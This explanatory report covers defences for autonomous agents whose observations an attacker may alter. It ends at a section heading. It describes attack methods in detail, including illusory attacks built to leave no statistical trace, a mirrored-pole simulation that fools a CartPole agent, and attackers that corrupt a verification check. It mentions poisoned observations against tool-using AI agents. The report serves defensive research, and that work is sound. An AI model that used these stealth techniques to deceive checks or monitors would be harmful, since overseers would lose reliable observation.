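# Active information gathering as a defence against perturbed observations

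## The problem: acting on observations that someone may have altered

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot, a power-grid controller or a language model that operates software, acts on what it observes. Anyone who can alter its observations can therefore steer it without changing its program or the world around it. Active information gathering is one defence. Before committing to an action, the agent uses up time or money, or delays its task, to consult a source that the attacker cannot alter or would find harder to alter. Much of the research comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

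*Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem in a small simulated grid. An agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it saw only the part of the grid in front of it. One cell was the goal and gave a reward of 1, but it looked like any other cell, so the agent had learned to find it from two landmarks, a red cell and a blue one. The researchers then trained an attacker, a second learning program that could only shift the two landmarks in the agent's view. They rewarded it for luring the agent into the cell north-west of the goal. The attacker learned to display both landmarks too far to the north-west, and the agent went to the wrong cell even though it navigated correctly from what it saw.

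The walls of the grid had not moved, and the attacker could not change how they looked, so the distances between landmarks and walls no longer matched the layout the agent had learned. An agent that checked these distances against that layout could have noticed the shift and steered by the walls instead. Franzmeyer and colleagues point this out, but their gridworld demonstrates only the attack. They froze the agent's policy while the attacker learned, did not train an agent to look at the walls, and report no experiment in which an agent that checks reaches the goal.

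### States, observations and beliefs

The usual model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of sequential choice in which the agent sees only signals of the true state. Its parts, much as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set them out in their survey of the field, are these:

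- The *state* s is the true condition of the world at a given moment. In the gridworld it includes the positions of the agent, the landmarks and the goal.
- An *action* a is something the agent can do. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- An *observation* o is the signal the agent receives. The observation function O(o | s) gives the probability of that signal in state s.
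- The *reward* r is a number the agent collects at each step. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- A *policy* π is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into a choice of action.

Since the agent cannot see s, it keeps a *belief* b, a probability for every state the world might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI systems that retrieve documents before they answer, gives the revision in one line:

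b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here O also depends on the action, because where an agent looks affects what it sees. The sum on the right predicts which state the world has probably moved to. The factor O then raises the probability of states that make the new observation likely and lowers the rest. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the gridworld agent is unsure only of the *attack status*, which is whether someone is shifting the landmarks. It starts with a 10 per cent belief that it is under attack. It then turns to a wall and counts a distance that is one cell off. Suppose an agent under attack gets such a count 90 per cent of the time, and an agent not under attack gets one 5 per cent of the time, by miscounting. The attack status does not change between steps, so the prediction step does not change the belief. The products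 are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 for an attack and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for no attack. Dividing 0.090 by their sum gives 0.67, so the agent's belief that it is under attack rises from 10 per cent to 67 per cent. A second, independent count with the same result would raise it to 97 per cent.

Looking again at only the landmarks might not help. If the attacker displays them as they could appear without tampering, the reading is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the belief stays at 10 per cent however often the agent looks. An agent whose designer never considered tampering is worse off, because it gives the attack a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents that call software tools, uses the same model and locates the weakness in the same term, the likelihood O. A poisoned observation corrupts O, and the agent's belief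 drifts away from the real state of its environment.

### What the attacker can do

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a threat model that later studies adopted. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent another state, ν(s). The agent chooses its action from what it sees, according to π(a | ν(s)), but the environment still evolves from s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route using incorrect GPS coordinates. The car's actual position hasn't changed, so the route may run into a wall.

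The attacker can alter observations only within a budget, which Zhang and colleagues define as a set B(s) of the states that the attacker may display in place of s. These are usually close neighbours of s, such as readings within a sensor's margin of error. Without a limit, the attacker could display the same observation in every state, making the observations worthless. But a limit on distance does not by itself provide a clean source, meaning an observation channel the attacker cannot alter, because the attacker may still change every reading slightly. The gridworld attacker faced a different restriction. It could alter only the landmarks, so the walls remained trustworthy.

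The danger an attacker poses depends on what it knows as well as what it can alter. Schott and colleagues separate white-box attackers, who know the agent's policy and its parameters, from black-box attackers, who have to watch the agent, query it or practise on a substitute. Attackers also differ in what they see while the agent is running. In the formal analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sees the true current state and responds only to that, so the same state always produces the same false observation. In a later version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues let the attacker also use the history of the agent's observations and actions. This attacker is much more dangerous because it can keep its false observations consistent from one step to the next and could notice that the agent has started checking.

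### Tampering, noise and a changed world

Ordinary sensor noise also makes an agent's observations differ from the true state, and POMDPs routinely handle it. But this noise does not depend on how much harm an error would cause. A receiver's error is about the same on an open plain as beside a cliff, whereas an attacker can introduce an error only when the agent is near the cliff.

Whether a POMDP still describes the situation depends on whether the attacker's strategy is fixed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a POMDP does not describe it, because observation probabilities cannot express a worst case. Franzmeyer and colleagues later proved that an agent facing an attacker with a fixed strategy is in a POMDP, provided the state also records the history. The two results are compatible. When the attacker's strategy is fixed, the tampering is part of an observation function that the agent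 can learn, but if the attacker chooses its strategy in response to the agent's policy, that function changes whenever the policy does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) bases a training method on this distinction, alternating between training an attacker against a fixed agent and training an agent against a fixed attacker. The worked example above assumes a fixed strategy. Its 90 and 5 per cent must stay constant while the agent relies on them, and an attacker who knows or learns how the agent checks has good reason to change them.

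A perturbed observation also differs from a changed world. If someone moves the landmarks, the agent sees accurately and the world is different. Schott and colleagues note that a false observation affects the future only if it changes what the agent does, while a change in how the world responds to actions affects everything that follows. It therefore makes sense to check before acting, because a deception that the agent catches in time does no harm beyond the effort of checking. In practice, the agent can find it hard to tell the two cases apart. In the gridworld, the distance from landmark to wall would be wrong whether someone had moved the landmarks or only their image, and the agent could not tell which from that measurement. It would do well to follow the walls in either case.

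### Four ways to respond

One response is to make the policy insensitive, so that small changes in the observation hardly change the action. Zhang and colleagues do this with a penalty during training, which made agents considerably more robust in experiments on ten environments, from Atari games to continuous control tasks. Other designers train the agent against simulated attacks, or add random noise to copies of each observation and pool the resulting choices. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attacker can never reduce the agent's total discounted reward by more than a constant times the largest gap between its action probabilities in a true state and in a permitted false one. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, or about 19,800 times that reward when γ is 0.99. Since no policy could lose more than 200 times the largest reward at that discount, the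 guarantee is informative only when the gap is around one per cent or less. Insensitivity can also mean giving up useful information. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best with accurate observations gets no reward under attack, and a policy that acts at random does better because it ignores the observations.

The agent can instead try to infer the true state from its history. Schott and colleagues cite work in which policies with memory are more robust, since one false frame has less influence among many true ones. Memory helps against an attacker who alters frames only occasionally, but much less when every frame is false and the frames are consistent with each other.

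The agent can instead detect the attack and stop. It computes how probable its sequence of observations is under its own model of the world, and raises an alarm when that probability falls below a threshold. In 2022 Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two attackers on a second, smaller grid, with a goal worth 1 and a lava cell worth −1. The first attacker learned to alter as little as possible. It steered the agent into the lava by changing a single reading, but this made the agent appear to jump between two cells that no single move connects, which an agent with a model of the grid could have caught. The second attacker was penalised for every impossible reading. It displaced the agent's apparent position consistently, and the agent walked into the lava without seeing anything odd. This is an illusory attack, in which the altered observations fit the statistics of an unattacked world. Staying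 hidden limited the attacker. When the researchers varied the starting cell, they found one from which no consistent sequence of false readings led to the lava, and the attacker did not attack the agent that started there.

An agent that detects an altered observation also needs a way to respond. Schott and colleagues observe that detection suits settings where the agent need not act on every observation, but a car at speed has to. The document-retrieving system in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* has a guard that keeps a running estimate of malicious intent and can approve, mitigate or refuse, but none of these options gathers more evidence.

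Insensitivity, inference from history and detection are passive defences, because they work with the observations that arrive anyway. The remaining defence is active sensing, which means choosing actions partly or wholly for the information they bring. How much an observer learns depends heavily on where it looks. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) describes an observer who may place one monitor to find out which of two destinations someone is heading for. A monitor on the stretch common to both routes will almost certainly trigger, so the observer will learn almost nothing. A monitor on a cell that only one route crosses is informative whether or not it triggers. This example assumes that the person is unaware of the observer and does not react, an assumption that fails when there is an attacker.

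In a 2022 paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues applied active sensing to perturbed observations. They used the term "realism feedback" for a source of information that the attacker cannot alter. Their example is a rescue robot whose cameras an attacker can deceive but whose internal accelerometers and logs the attacker cannot reach. They wrote that such channels allow "preventative information gathering" and suggested doing this with VariBAD, a 2020 method by Zintgraf and colleagues for learning Bayes-adaptive policies, which take into account what they will learn about an unknown environment. They concluded that agents must seek realism feedback to withstand illusory attacks. The argument is a good one, but in 2022 it had not been tested with an agent that sought such feedback.

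### Having a clean source, using it and choosing to pay for it

Later studies often fail to distinguish three things that can occur separately: having a clean source of information, using it well, and choosing to spend resources on it when the agent could do without it.

The later version of the paper by Franzmeyer and colleagues separates the first two. The task was CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity, and it scored 500 without an attack. An attacker then altered either the cart readings or the pole readings and left the other pair unaltered.

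| Clean readings | Agent with ordinary training | Agent trained against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 9.8 | 182.4 |
| Cart | 8.8 | 15.5 |

With ordinary training, the agent received clean pole readings at every step but still failed almost immediately, because it had never had a reason to prefer them. Training against an attacker raised the score to 182, presumably because the agent learned which readings to rely on, but this is still far below 500. The same training did little for an agent whose clean readings were of the cart. Those readings were nearly useless despite being clean, because they give less information about whether the pole is falling.

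In that experiment, however, the agent received clean readings automatically at every step, so it never had to decide whether to consult them. Even the landmark gridworld would have been a weak test of that decision. It gave a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalty for extra moves, so turning to find a wall would only have delayed the agent briefly.

An agent has to choose what to observe when observing has a cost. In the model of *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025), every sensor has its own cost, and the agent picks a set of sensors at each step according to its current belief. The model treats the sensors as independent given the true state. This is reasonable for separate instruments but fails if one attacker controls two of them, because their agreement is then weak evidence. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*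 (2026) is closer to the kind of costly check this report covers. Its controller tracks the probability that a sensor is under attack, probes that sensor only while the probability is in a middle range, and otherwise operates as normal. A simplified version of the problem shows why. The agent can read the attack status through a less accurate sensor or through a more accurate one that adds a fixed cost each time. When the agent is already nearly certain, the more accurate reading is unlikely to change its belief enough to justify the added cost.

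## What an agent can and cannot detect without a clean source

With a good passive defence, the agent may not need to stop and look around, and its designer may not need to add a second sensor. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Zhang and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. An ordinary agent scored −21, while an agent trained with their penalty for sensitivity scored 21. In Humanoid, where the agent moves a simulated two-legged body forward, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. The penalised agent's reward fell only from 6,624 to 6,074.

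### Training for the worst case

Behind these results is the threat model with the budget B(s), which Zhang and colleagues call the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For any given policy π, the worst an attacker can do follows from a recursion:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s under the most damaging attack, ŝ is the false state the attacker displays, and R is the reward for a single step. If a designer starts from any guess for V and applies the formula repeatedly, the values will converge on the right ones.

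It is fairly easy, at least in a small environment, to find out how badly a given policy can fail, but harder to find the best policy. When the agent sees the state exactly, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that under attack there may be no such policy if the agent acts only on its current observation. The attacker can make different states look alike, so the agent has to respond to them in the same way, and a response that helps in one may hurt in another. They also constructed a case in which a randomised policy beats every deterministic one.

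The sensitivity penalty avoids the search for a best policy. During training, the algorithm looks for the permitted false state that would change the agent's action most, and penalises the agent according to the size of that change. Too large a penalty makes the agent unresponsive. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent's reward without an attack was about 1,436 at the largest penalty tried in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compared with about 3,705 at a better setting.

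Adversarial training, which exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, is not always dependable. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a fairly simple attacker altering half of its training steps, the agent's reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174. The learned-adversary paper got better results by training the attacker and the agent in turns. In HalfCheetah, a running task, one of the paper's attackers made an ordinary agent run backwards and score −660 instead of 7,117. An agent with memory, trained against such attackers and with a sensitivity penalty, still scored 4,806 under the worst of six types of attack.

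The same paper shows that a policy can be fragile even without a neural network, though part of the trouble with ordinary agents is that their networks misread slightly altered inputs. On a small grid with traps, the agent's policy was a table of moves. An attacker that could shift the agent's reported position by only one cell repeatedly made it step into a trap. When given the attacker's exact rule, a standard POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that obtained close to the full reward, even though the agent still had no reading it could trust. This is about as well as a passive defence can do, and it depended on the attacker's rule being fixed and known.

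### Tracking where the true state could be

A defender will rarely know the attacker's rule. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) assumes only that the agent knows roughly how far a reading can be from the truth. The agent keeps a set M of the states it might be in, without assigning them probabilities. After each action, it replaces M with every state that could follow from a member of M, then discards the states that are too far from the new reading. It then looks up the reward each action would bring in each remaining state and takes the action with the best worst case.

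Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and an attacker can shift its position reading by at most one cell. The robot reads 4, so it must be in cell 3, 4 or 5. It moves one cell to the right and must now be in 4, 5 or 6. If the next reading is 3, the true cell is 2, 3 or 4, and only cell 4 fits both conditions, so the attacker's inconsistent shifts have revealed the robot's position. But if the attacker adds one to every reading, the robot reads 4, then 5, then 6, and after a hundred moves it still has three candidate cells.

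The true cell always stays in the set, so the robot can at least plan for it. The drawback is that the robot must act cautiously, since the state it plans for can be up to two cells from the true one. Caution also helps little when two candidates require opposite actions. Sun and Zheng leave open the problem of how an attacker might exploit or even manipulate the agent's belief.

For games that the agent sees as raw images, the defence adds a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. Changing pixels one by one mostly produces frames that the game could never display, and the model moves these towards frames that the game could display. It works without information about the size of the changes. However, a false frame that the game could really have displayed already looks clean, so the model has no basis for altering it.

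Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, criticise both sensitivity penalties and worst-case planning. A penalty makes an attack less likely to change the agent's action, but an attack that succeeds does as much damage as before. Worst-case planning earns less reward when there is no attacker. They instead use the *adversarial counterfactual error*, which is the value a policy would have without an attack minus its value under attack, where the agent has only a belief about the true state. The learning algorithm estimates the part of this error that the agent can influence, multiplies it by a chosen weight, and subtracts it from the usual learning signal. An agent trained this way should learn to avoid situations where a false reading would do great harm, such as driving along the edge of a cliff.

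The rest of the error is at most γKΞ/(1 − γ). K is the highest value of any state, and Ξ bounds the difference between the distribution of next states the agent would predict from its current reading and the distribution of its next reading. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, K can be as high as 100, and the bound then exceeds the whole range of possible values once Ξ passes about one per cent. The theorem motivates the method but guarantees little in practice. Stronger evidence comes from experiments on robot control, Atari games and highway driving, where the method outperformed leading alternatives.

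Belaire and colleagues also describe a rival method, Protected, that prepares a set of policies in training and then takes 800 complete runs during use to find which works best against the attacker it meets. They object that a self-driving car cannot adapt to an attacker after it has crashed. A deeper difficulty is that an agent that learns from its runs has to know which of them went badly.

### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

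The defences above rely on a limit to how far a reading can be from the truth, or on some irregularity in what the attacker displays. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, drop the limit on distance and put one on detectability in its place. In their definition, an ε-illusory attack is the strategy ν that solves this problem:

minimise the agent's expected total reward, subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρᵥ) ≤ ε

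A history h is everything the agent observes and does in an episode. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each history without an attack, and ρᵥ gives its probability when the attacker uses ν. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(ρ ‖ ρᵥ) = Σₕ ρ(h) log [ρ(h) / ρᵥ(h)]

The logarithm measures how much evidence a single history provides that there is no attack. It is positive if the history is more probable without an attack, negative if it is more probable with one, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. The divergence is the average of this evidence over the histories that occur without an attack. It is zero only if histories have the same distribution with and without an attack.

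By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, the best possible detector compares this log ratio with a threshold. When the divergence is zero, the log ratio is zero for every history, so the detector can do no better than raise alarms at random. If it raises an alarm in 3 per cent of unattacked episodes, it will also raise one in exactly 3 per cent of attacked episodes.

A small positive ε also limits detectors. With natural logarithms and ε at 0.01, a detector with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate can catch at most about 6 per cent of attacked episodes. This limit applies to a single episode, but evidence accumulates across independent episodes. Over 100 episodes the total divergence can reach 1, which raises the limit to about 69 per cent. An attacker with a small positive ε may therefore be discovered eventually, while one with an ε of zero can continue indefinitely.

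### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single-step decision. The world is in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The agent receives a report of the state and chooses between two actions, one right for A and the other for B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a right choice earn 1 and a wrong one 0.

An attacker who always lies reduces a trusting agent's reward to 0, but also reverses the frequencies of the reports, so the agent sees "A" two thirds of the time instead of one third. The KL divergence between the two report distributions is (1/3) log 2, or about 0.23 nats per episode, so after 13 episodes the evidence typically favours an attack by about 20 to 1.

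The illusory attacker always reports "B" when the state is A. When the state is B, it reports "A" half the time and "B" the other half. Reports of "A" therefore have probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and reports of "B" have probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. These are the same probabilities as without an attack, so the divergence is zero. The table gives the expected reward of four kinds of agent.

| Agent | No attack | Attacker always lies | Illusory attacker |
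|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the report | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignores the report and bets on B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Knows the attacker's rule and responds as well as possible | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Reads the state from a clean source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the constant liar, an agent that knows the rule can invert each report and recover the true state. Knowing the rule helps much less against the illusory attacker. After a report of "A", the agent can be certain that the state is B. After a report of "B", the two states are equally likely, so the agent is right half the time whatever it chooses. Each case contributes 1/3 to its accuracy, for a total of 2/3, which is no better than ignoring the reports. No attacker could reduce an informed agent's accuracy below 2/3, because the agent can always bet on B and be right that often.

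An agent might suspect the attack without knowing whether it is happening. The reports cannot change its suspicion, just as consistently shifted landmarks could not in the gridworld. It does best to follow the reports as long as it gives an attack a probability below one half. An agent with a 10 per cent suspicion will therefore keep trusting them, and if the attack is real it will keep earning 1/3. By the same arithmetic, trusting the reports in this example beats ignoring them as long as fewer than one in three is false, and the illusory attacker falsifies two in three.

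The rewards in the original example are different. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the trusting agent an expected return of 1 without an attack, 0 against the constant liar and 1/6 against the illusory attacker. If wrong choices earn nothing, these figures imply a reward of 2 for a right choice in state A and 1/2 in state B. With these rewards, an informed agent should bet on A after a report of "B", because A is the more valuable state. Its expected return is then 5/6, compared with at most 2/3 if it ignored the reports. An undetectable attack can therefore still leave some information in the reports for an agent that knows how the attacker produces them.

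But the agent has to learn this from a source other than the reports. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' model, the agent can practise against any attacker during training but doesn't know which one it will face.

### Where perfect illusions fail

The attacker in the example could lie undetected because the state was random. If every episode instead started in the same state and each action had only one possible result, the agent could predict every observation from its own actions, and any alteration would contradict the prediction. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove with two small graphs that perfect illusory attacks, those with zero divergence, exist in some environments but not in others.

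Symmetry helps the attacker. In the graph that allows a perfect attack, the agent is equally likely to start in either of two positions, so an attacker can swap their labels without changing how often each appears. The researchers used the same trick in four simulated control tasks, including the pole-balancing task CartPole. The attacker replaces the first reading with its mirror image, which is an equally common start, so a pole leaning slightly left appears to lean slightly right. From then on, the attacker ignores the real pole and shows the agent a simulated one that responds correctly to its actions, so the agent balances the simulated pole and the real one falls.

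This attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must control all the relevant readings, see the agent's actions and have an accurate model of the task. The readings also move further from the truth as the two poles diverge, which breaks the assumption that Sun and Zheng's agent depends on. If the agent in the corridor wrongly believes that a reading can be off by at most one cell, it may discard the true cell from its set and then plan confidently using only wrong ones.

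An agent can withstand even a perfect illusion if a fixed sequence of actions reaches the goal from every starting state, because it can carry out that sequence whatever the attacker displays. Something like this may have protected the agent in Hopper, which kept 679 of its usual 958 points under the mirrored attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the robot's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent observes. The need to keep the illusion consistent can also limit where the attacker can lead the agent, as it did in the lava grid.

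### What the limit on detection covers

In a 2023 preprint of the same work, Franzmeyer and colleagues state the limit as a theorem. They describe a procedure that would reveal any difference between the attacked and unattacked observation processes, and prove that a perfect illusory attack passes it even if the agent collects unlimited samples. One step tests whether each observation depends only on the previous observation and action, as it would in the unattacked task. An attacker who produces false readings from a hidden true state can easily violate that condition. The theorem applies to all detectors that work from the history of observations and actions, whatever their computing power.

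That history does not include rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent cannot independently measure its reward while in use, and add that in many tasks rewards arrive too rarely or too late to help. Without this assumption, a trusting agent in the one-step example that could see its results would find that it was right a third of the time instead of always, and would become suspicious within a few episodes. Any outcome that the agent can observe and the attacker cannot alter is a clean source, even if nobody intended it as one.

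The definition also compares the histories that arise under the agent's own policy. An attacker might match those histories perfectly but have no consistent response to an action the agent never normally takes. Taking such an action could expose the attacker without any clean source. It would not expose the mirrored attack on CartPole, because the simulated pole responds correctly to any action.

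The theorem covers only perfect attacks, but the attacks the researchers trained by reinforcement learning are approximations. In the preprint, training penalises the attacker whenever a reading differs from what the previous reading and action predict. This encourages readings that are plausible from one step to the next, but small errors could add up over many steps. The detector in their experiments also checked single steps, so its failure to catch most of these attacks is weaker evidence than the theorem. A detector that compared readings across many steps might do better, though Franzmeyer and colleagues note that such tests can need a lot of data.

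An agent that cannot detect an attack may still limit the damage, as the one-step agent does by ignoring its reports. In the preprint's experiments, general-purpose robustness methods gave little protection against such attacks. Without a defence, perfect illusory attacks did 57 per cent of the maximum damage on the researchers' normalised scale, averaged over the four tasks. Smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations, reduced this to 53 per cent, while with adversarial training it was 65 per cent. Smoothing helped more against a conventional attack with a large budget, reducing the damage from 87 to 62 per cent.

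## When one check is worth its cost

In the one-step example, an agent that could read the state from a clean source earned the full reward whatever the attacker did. That reading required no money or time. When a reading does require them, the agent has to decide whether to take it, usually without knowing whether anyone is attacking.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the loss an agent expects without a check minus the loss it expects with one:

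V = minₐ E[loss(a)] − Eₒ[ minₐ E[loss(a) | o] ]

Here, a is an action and o is the result of the check. In the first term, the agent picks a single action to cover every case it considers possible. In the second, it sees the result first and can choose a different action for each one. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in the 1960s. The agent should make the check if V is greater than the cost of checking, measured in the same units as the loss.

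A check that cannot change the action has no value. If the agent would do the same thing after every possible result, the two terms are equal, however much the agent learns. A car that will brake anyway gains nothing from a test for tampering, even a perfect one.

V is also never negative if the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly, because the agent can ignore the result. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, traces this idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1967 that anyone who maximises expected utility should accept free and relevant information. Neth points out that Good's argument assumes this certainty, and that an agent that might, for example, overreact to a result can be better off without it.

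### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to go to one of two places, and its target is equally likely to be at either. A sensor indicates one of them. The sensor is always right unless it is under attack, in which case it is always wrong. The robot loses 10 points for going to the wrong place and 1 point for a check. It assigns probability p to the sensor being under attack.

Without a check, the robot can go where the sensor points, which is wrong with probability p, or to the other place, which is wrong with probability 1 − p. It chooses whichever is less likely to be wrong, so its expected loss is 10 × min(p, 1 − p). A perfect check removes that loss but adds a loss of 1. Checking is therefore better when 10 × min(p, 1 − p) > 1, that is, when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

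If the check instead indicates the wrong place 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the sensor is under attack, the robot does best to follow it when p is between 0.05 and 0.95. Its expected loss is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Adding the check's cost of 1 gives 1.5, which is less than the expected loss without the check when p is between 0.15 and 0.85.

| Belief p | Loss without a check | Loss plus cost, perfect check | Loss plus cost, check with 5% errors |
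|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At p = 0.03 the imperfect check doesn't reduce the loss. If it contradicts the sensor, the robot's belief in an attack rises from 3 to 37 per cent by Bayes' rule. That belief is still below one half, so the robot goes where the sensor pointed anyway.

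Checking is just as pointless at p = 0.97. The robot is nearly certain that the sensor is under attack, so it can do the opposite of what the sensor reads, as with the constant liar in the one-step example.

This upper limit depends on how the attack works. If an attacked sensor instead named a place at random, its reports would be wrong half the time and reversing them would not help. The robot's expected loss without a check would be 5p, and a perfect check would be worthwhile at every p above 0.2, including p = 1. The illusory attack in the one-step example is similar. A clean reading there is worth 2p/3 while p is below one half, and its value stays at 1/3 for every higher p because even an agent that knows about the attack cannot recover the state. A designer should therefore stop the agent from checking at high suspicion only if the agent has another way to infer the state, such as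 reversing a predictable lie or using another sensor.

The example also assumes that the attack does not affect the check's errors. Suppose instead that in half of all attacks, the attacker also makes an otherwise perfect check repeat the sensor's false report. If the check contradicts the sensor, the robot can tell there is an attack. If they agree, it cannot tell whether both are correct or both are false. The check is now worth making only when p is between 0.2 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 before. Above 0.6, agreement is weak evidence that the sensor's report is correct, and the robot does about as well by reversing the report without checking.

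### Choosing between checks

When an agent has several checks available, the best one can depend on what it already believes. Suppose the robot can choose between a strict check, which detects 60 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and a sensitive check, which detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time. The table leaves out the cost of checking.

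| Belief p | No check | Strict check | Sensitive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

At p = 0.1 the robot relies on its sensor unless an alarm gives strong evidence of an attack. The sensitive check raises too many false alarms for its alarms to be strong evidence. At p = 0.9 the robot relies on its sensor only if an all-clear gives strong evidence that there is no attack. The strict check misses 40 per cent of attacks, so its all-clear is too weak.

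Sometimes, though, one check is better than another whatever the agent believes and whatever is at stake. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, examined a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, an agent using A can achieve any expected losses that it could achieve using B. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever B is a garbled version of A, meaning that someone who saw only A's result could imitate B by adding noise. He also proved the converse for two hypotheses, such as attack and no attack. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the comparison in this two-hypothesis case depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are false alarms and missed attacks.

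Checks with two possible results can be compared by starting from even odds of an attack and working out the agent's belief that there is an attack after each result. Check A is more informative than check B if the agent is at least as suspicious after A's alarm as after B's, and at least as reassured after A's all-clear as after B's. By this test, neither the strict check nor the sensitive check is more informative than the other. An alarm raises the belief to 98 per cent with the strict check and 83 per cent with the sensitive one, but an all-clear lowers it to 29 per cent with the strict check and 1 per cent with the sensitive one.

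If one available check is more informative than any other and requires no more resources, an agent that can make a fixed number of independent checks should use that one every time. Blackwell notes that this beats even choosing each check based on earlier results.

### A cheap sensor and an expensive one

So far, the robot has had to choose between checking and not checking. In the two-sensor model from *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, the agent instead always gets a reading of the attack status and decides at each step whether to use the better sensor. The status changes at random from step to step. After each reading, the agent declares whether there is an attack. A wrong declaration carries a penalty of 1, and each use of the better sensor adds a penalty of λ.

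Suppose a sensor detects an attack with probability τ and raises a false alarm with probability α. An agent that starts with belief p, reads the sensor once and then declares the likelier status has this probability of being wrong:

L(p) = min[pτ, (1 − p)α] + min[p(1 − τ), (1 − p)(1 − α)]

The first term covers alarms. A true alarm has probability pτ and a false one has probability (1 − p)α. The agent assumes the likelier of the two, so its probability of error is the smaller one. The second term is the same calculation for all-clears.

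The benefit of the expensive sensor is the cheap sensor's L(p) minus the expensive sensor's L(p). A myopic rule, which counts only a check's benefit to the current decision, uses the expensive sensor whenever this benefit exceeds λ. The two-place example with 5 per cent errors is the limiting case in which the cheap sensor gives no information about the attack status. In that example, λ is 0.1 because the check costs a tenth as much as a wrong choice.

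A cheap sensor that provides some information can narrow the range of attack probabilities, p, over which checking an expensive sensor is worth its cost. Suppose the cheap sensor detects 70 per cent of attacks with 20 per cent false alarms, and the expensive one detects 95 per cent with 5 per cent false alarms. The benefit of the check is zero until p reaches 0.05. It rises to 0.17 at p = 0.22, where the cheap sensor begins to affect the agent's decision, then more slowly to a peak of about 0.22 at p = 0.73, and falls back to zero at p = 0.95.

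With λ at 0.1, the rule still uses the expensive sensor between 0.15 and 0.85, because near those limits the cheap reading isn't strong enough to change the agent's decision. With λ at 0.2, it uses the expensive sensor between 0.5 and 0.75. If the cheap sensor were uninformative, that range would be 0.25 to 0.75. If λ is above the peak, the rule never uses the expensive sensor.

The paper proves that the beliefs at which the myopic rule chooses the expensive sensor form a single interval, if there are any. The proof assumes that this sensor has fewer false alarms and more detections than the cheap one. It describes the benefit as concave over the whole range of beliefs, which is not quite right, because the benefit is flat at both ends and a concave function cannot be flat and then rise. But the benefit is zero on the flat ends and concave between them, so the beliefs at which it exceeds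 any positive λ still form one interval.

A second theorem compares the myopic rule with the optimal policy, which minimises the total discounted cost over all future steps. Wherever the myopic rule uses the expensive sensor, the optimal policy does too. This is because a better reading also leaves the agent better informed at the next step, so it is worth at least as much as its benefit to the current decision. The optimal policy may also use the sensor at beliefs where the myopic rule does not. A designer who can compute only the myopic interval can therefore treat it as the minimum range of beliefs over which the agent should check.

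### How soon to check again

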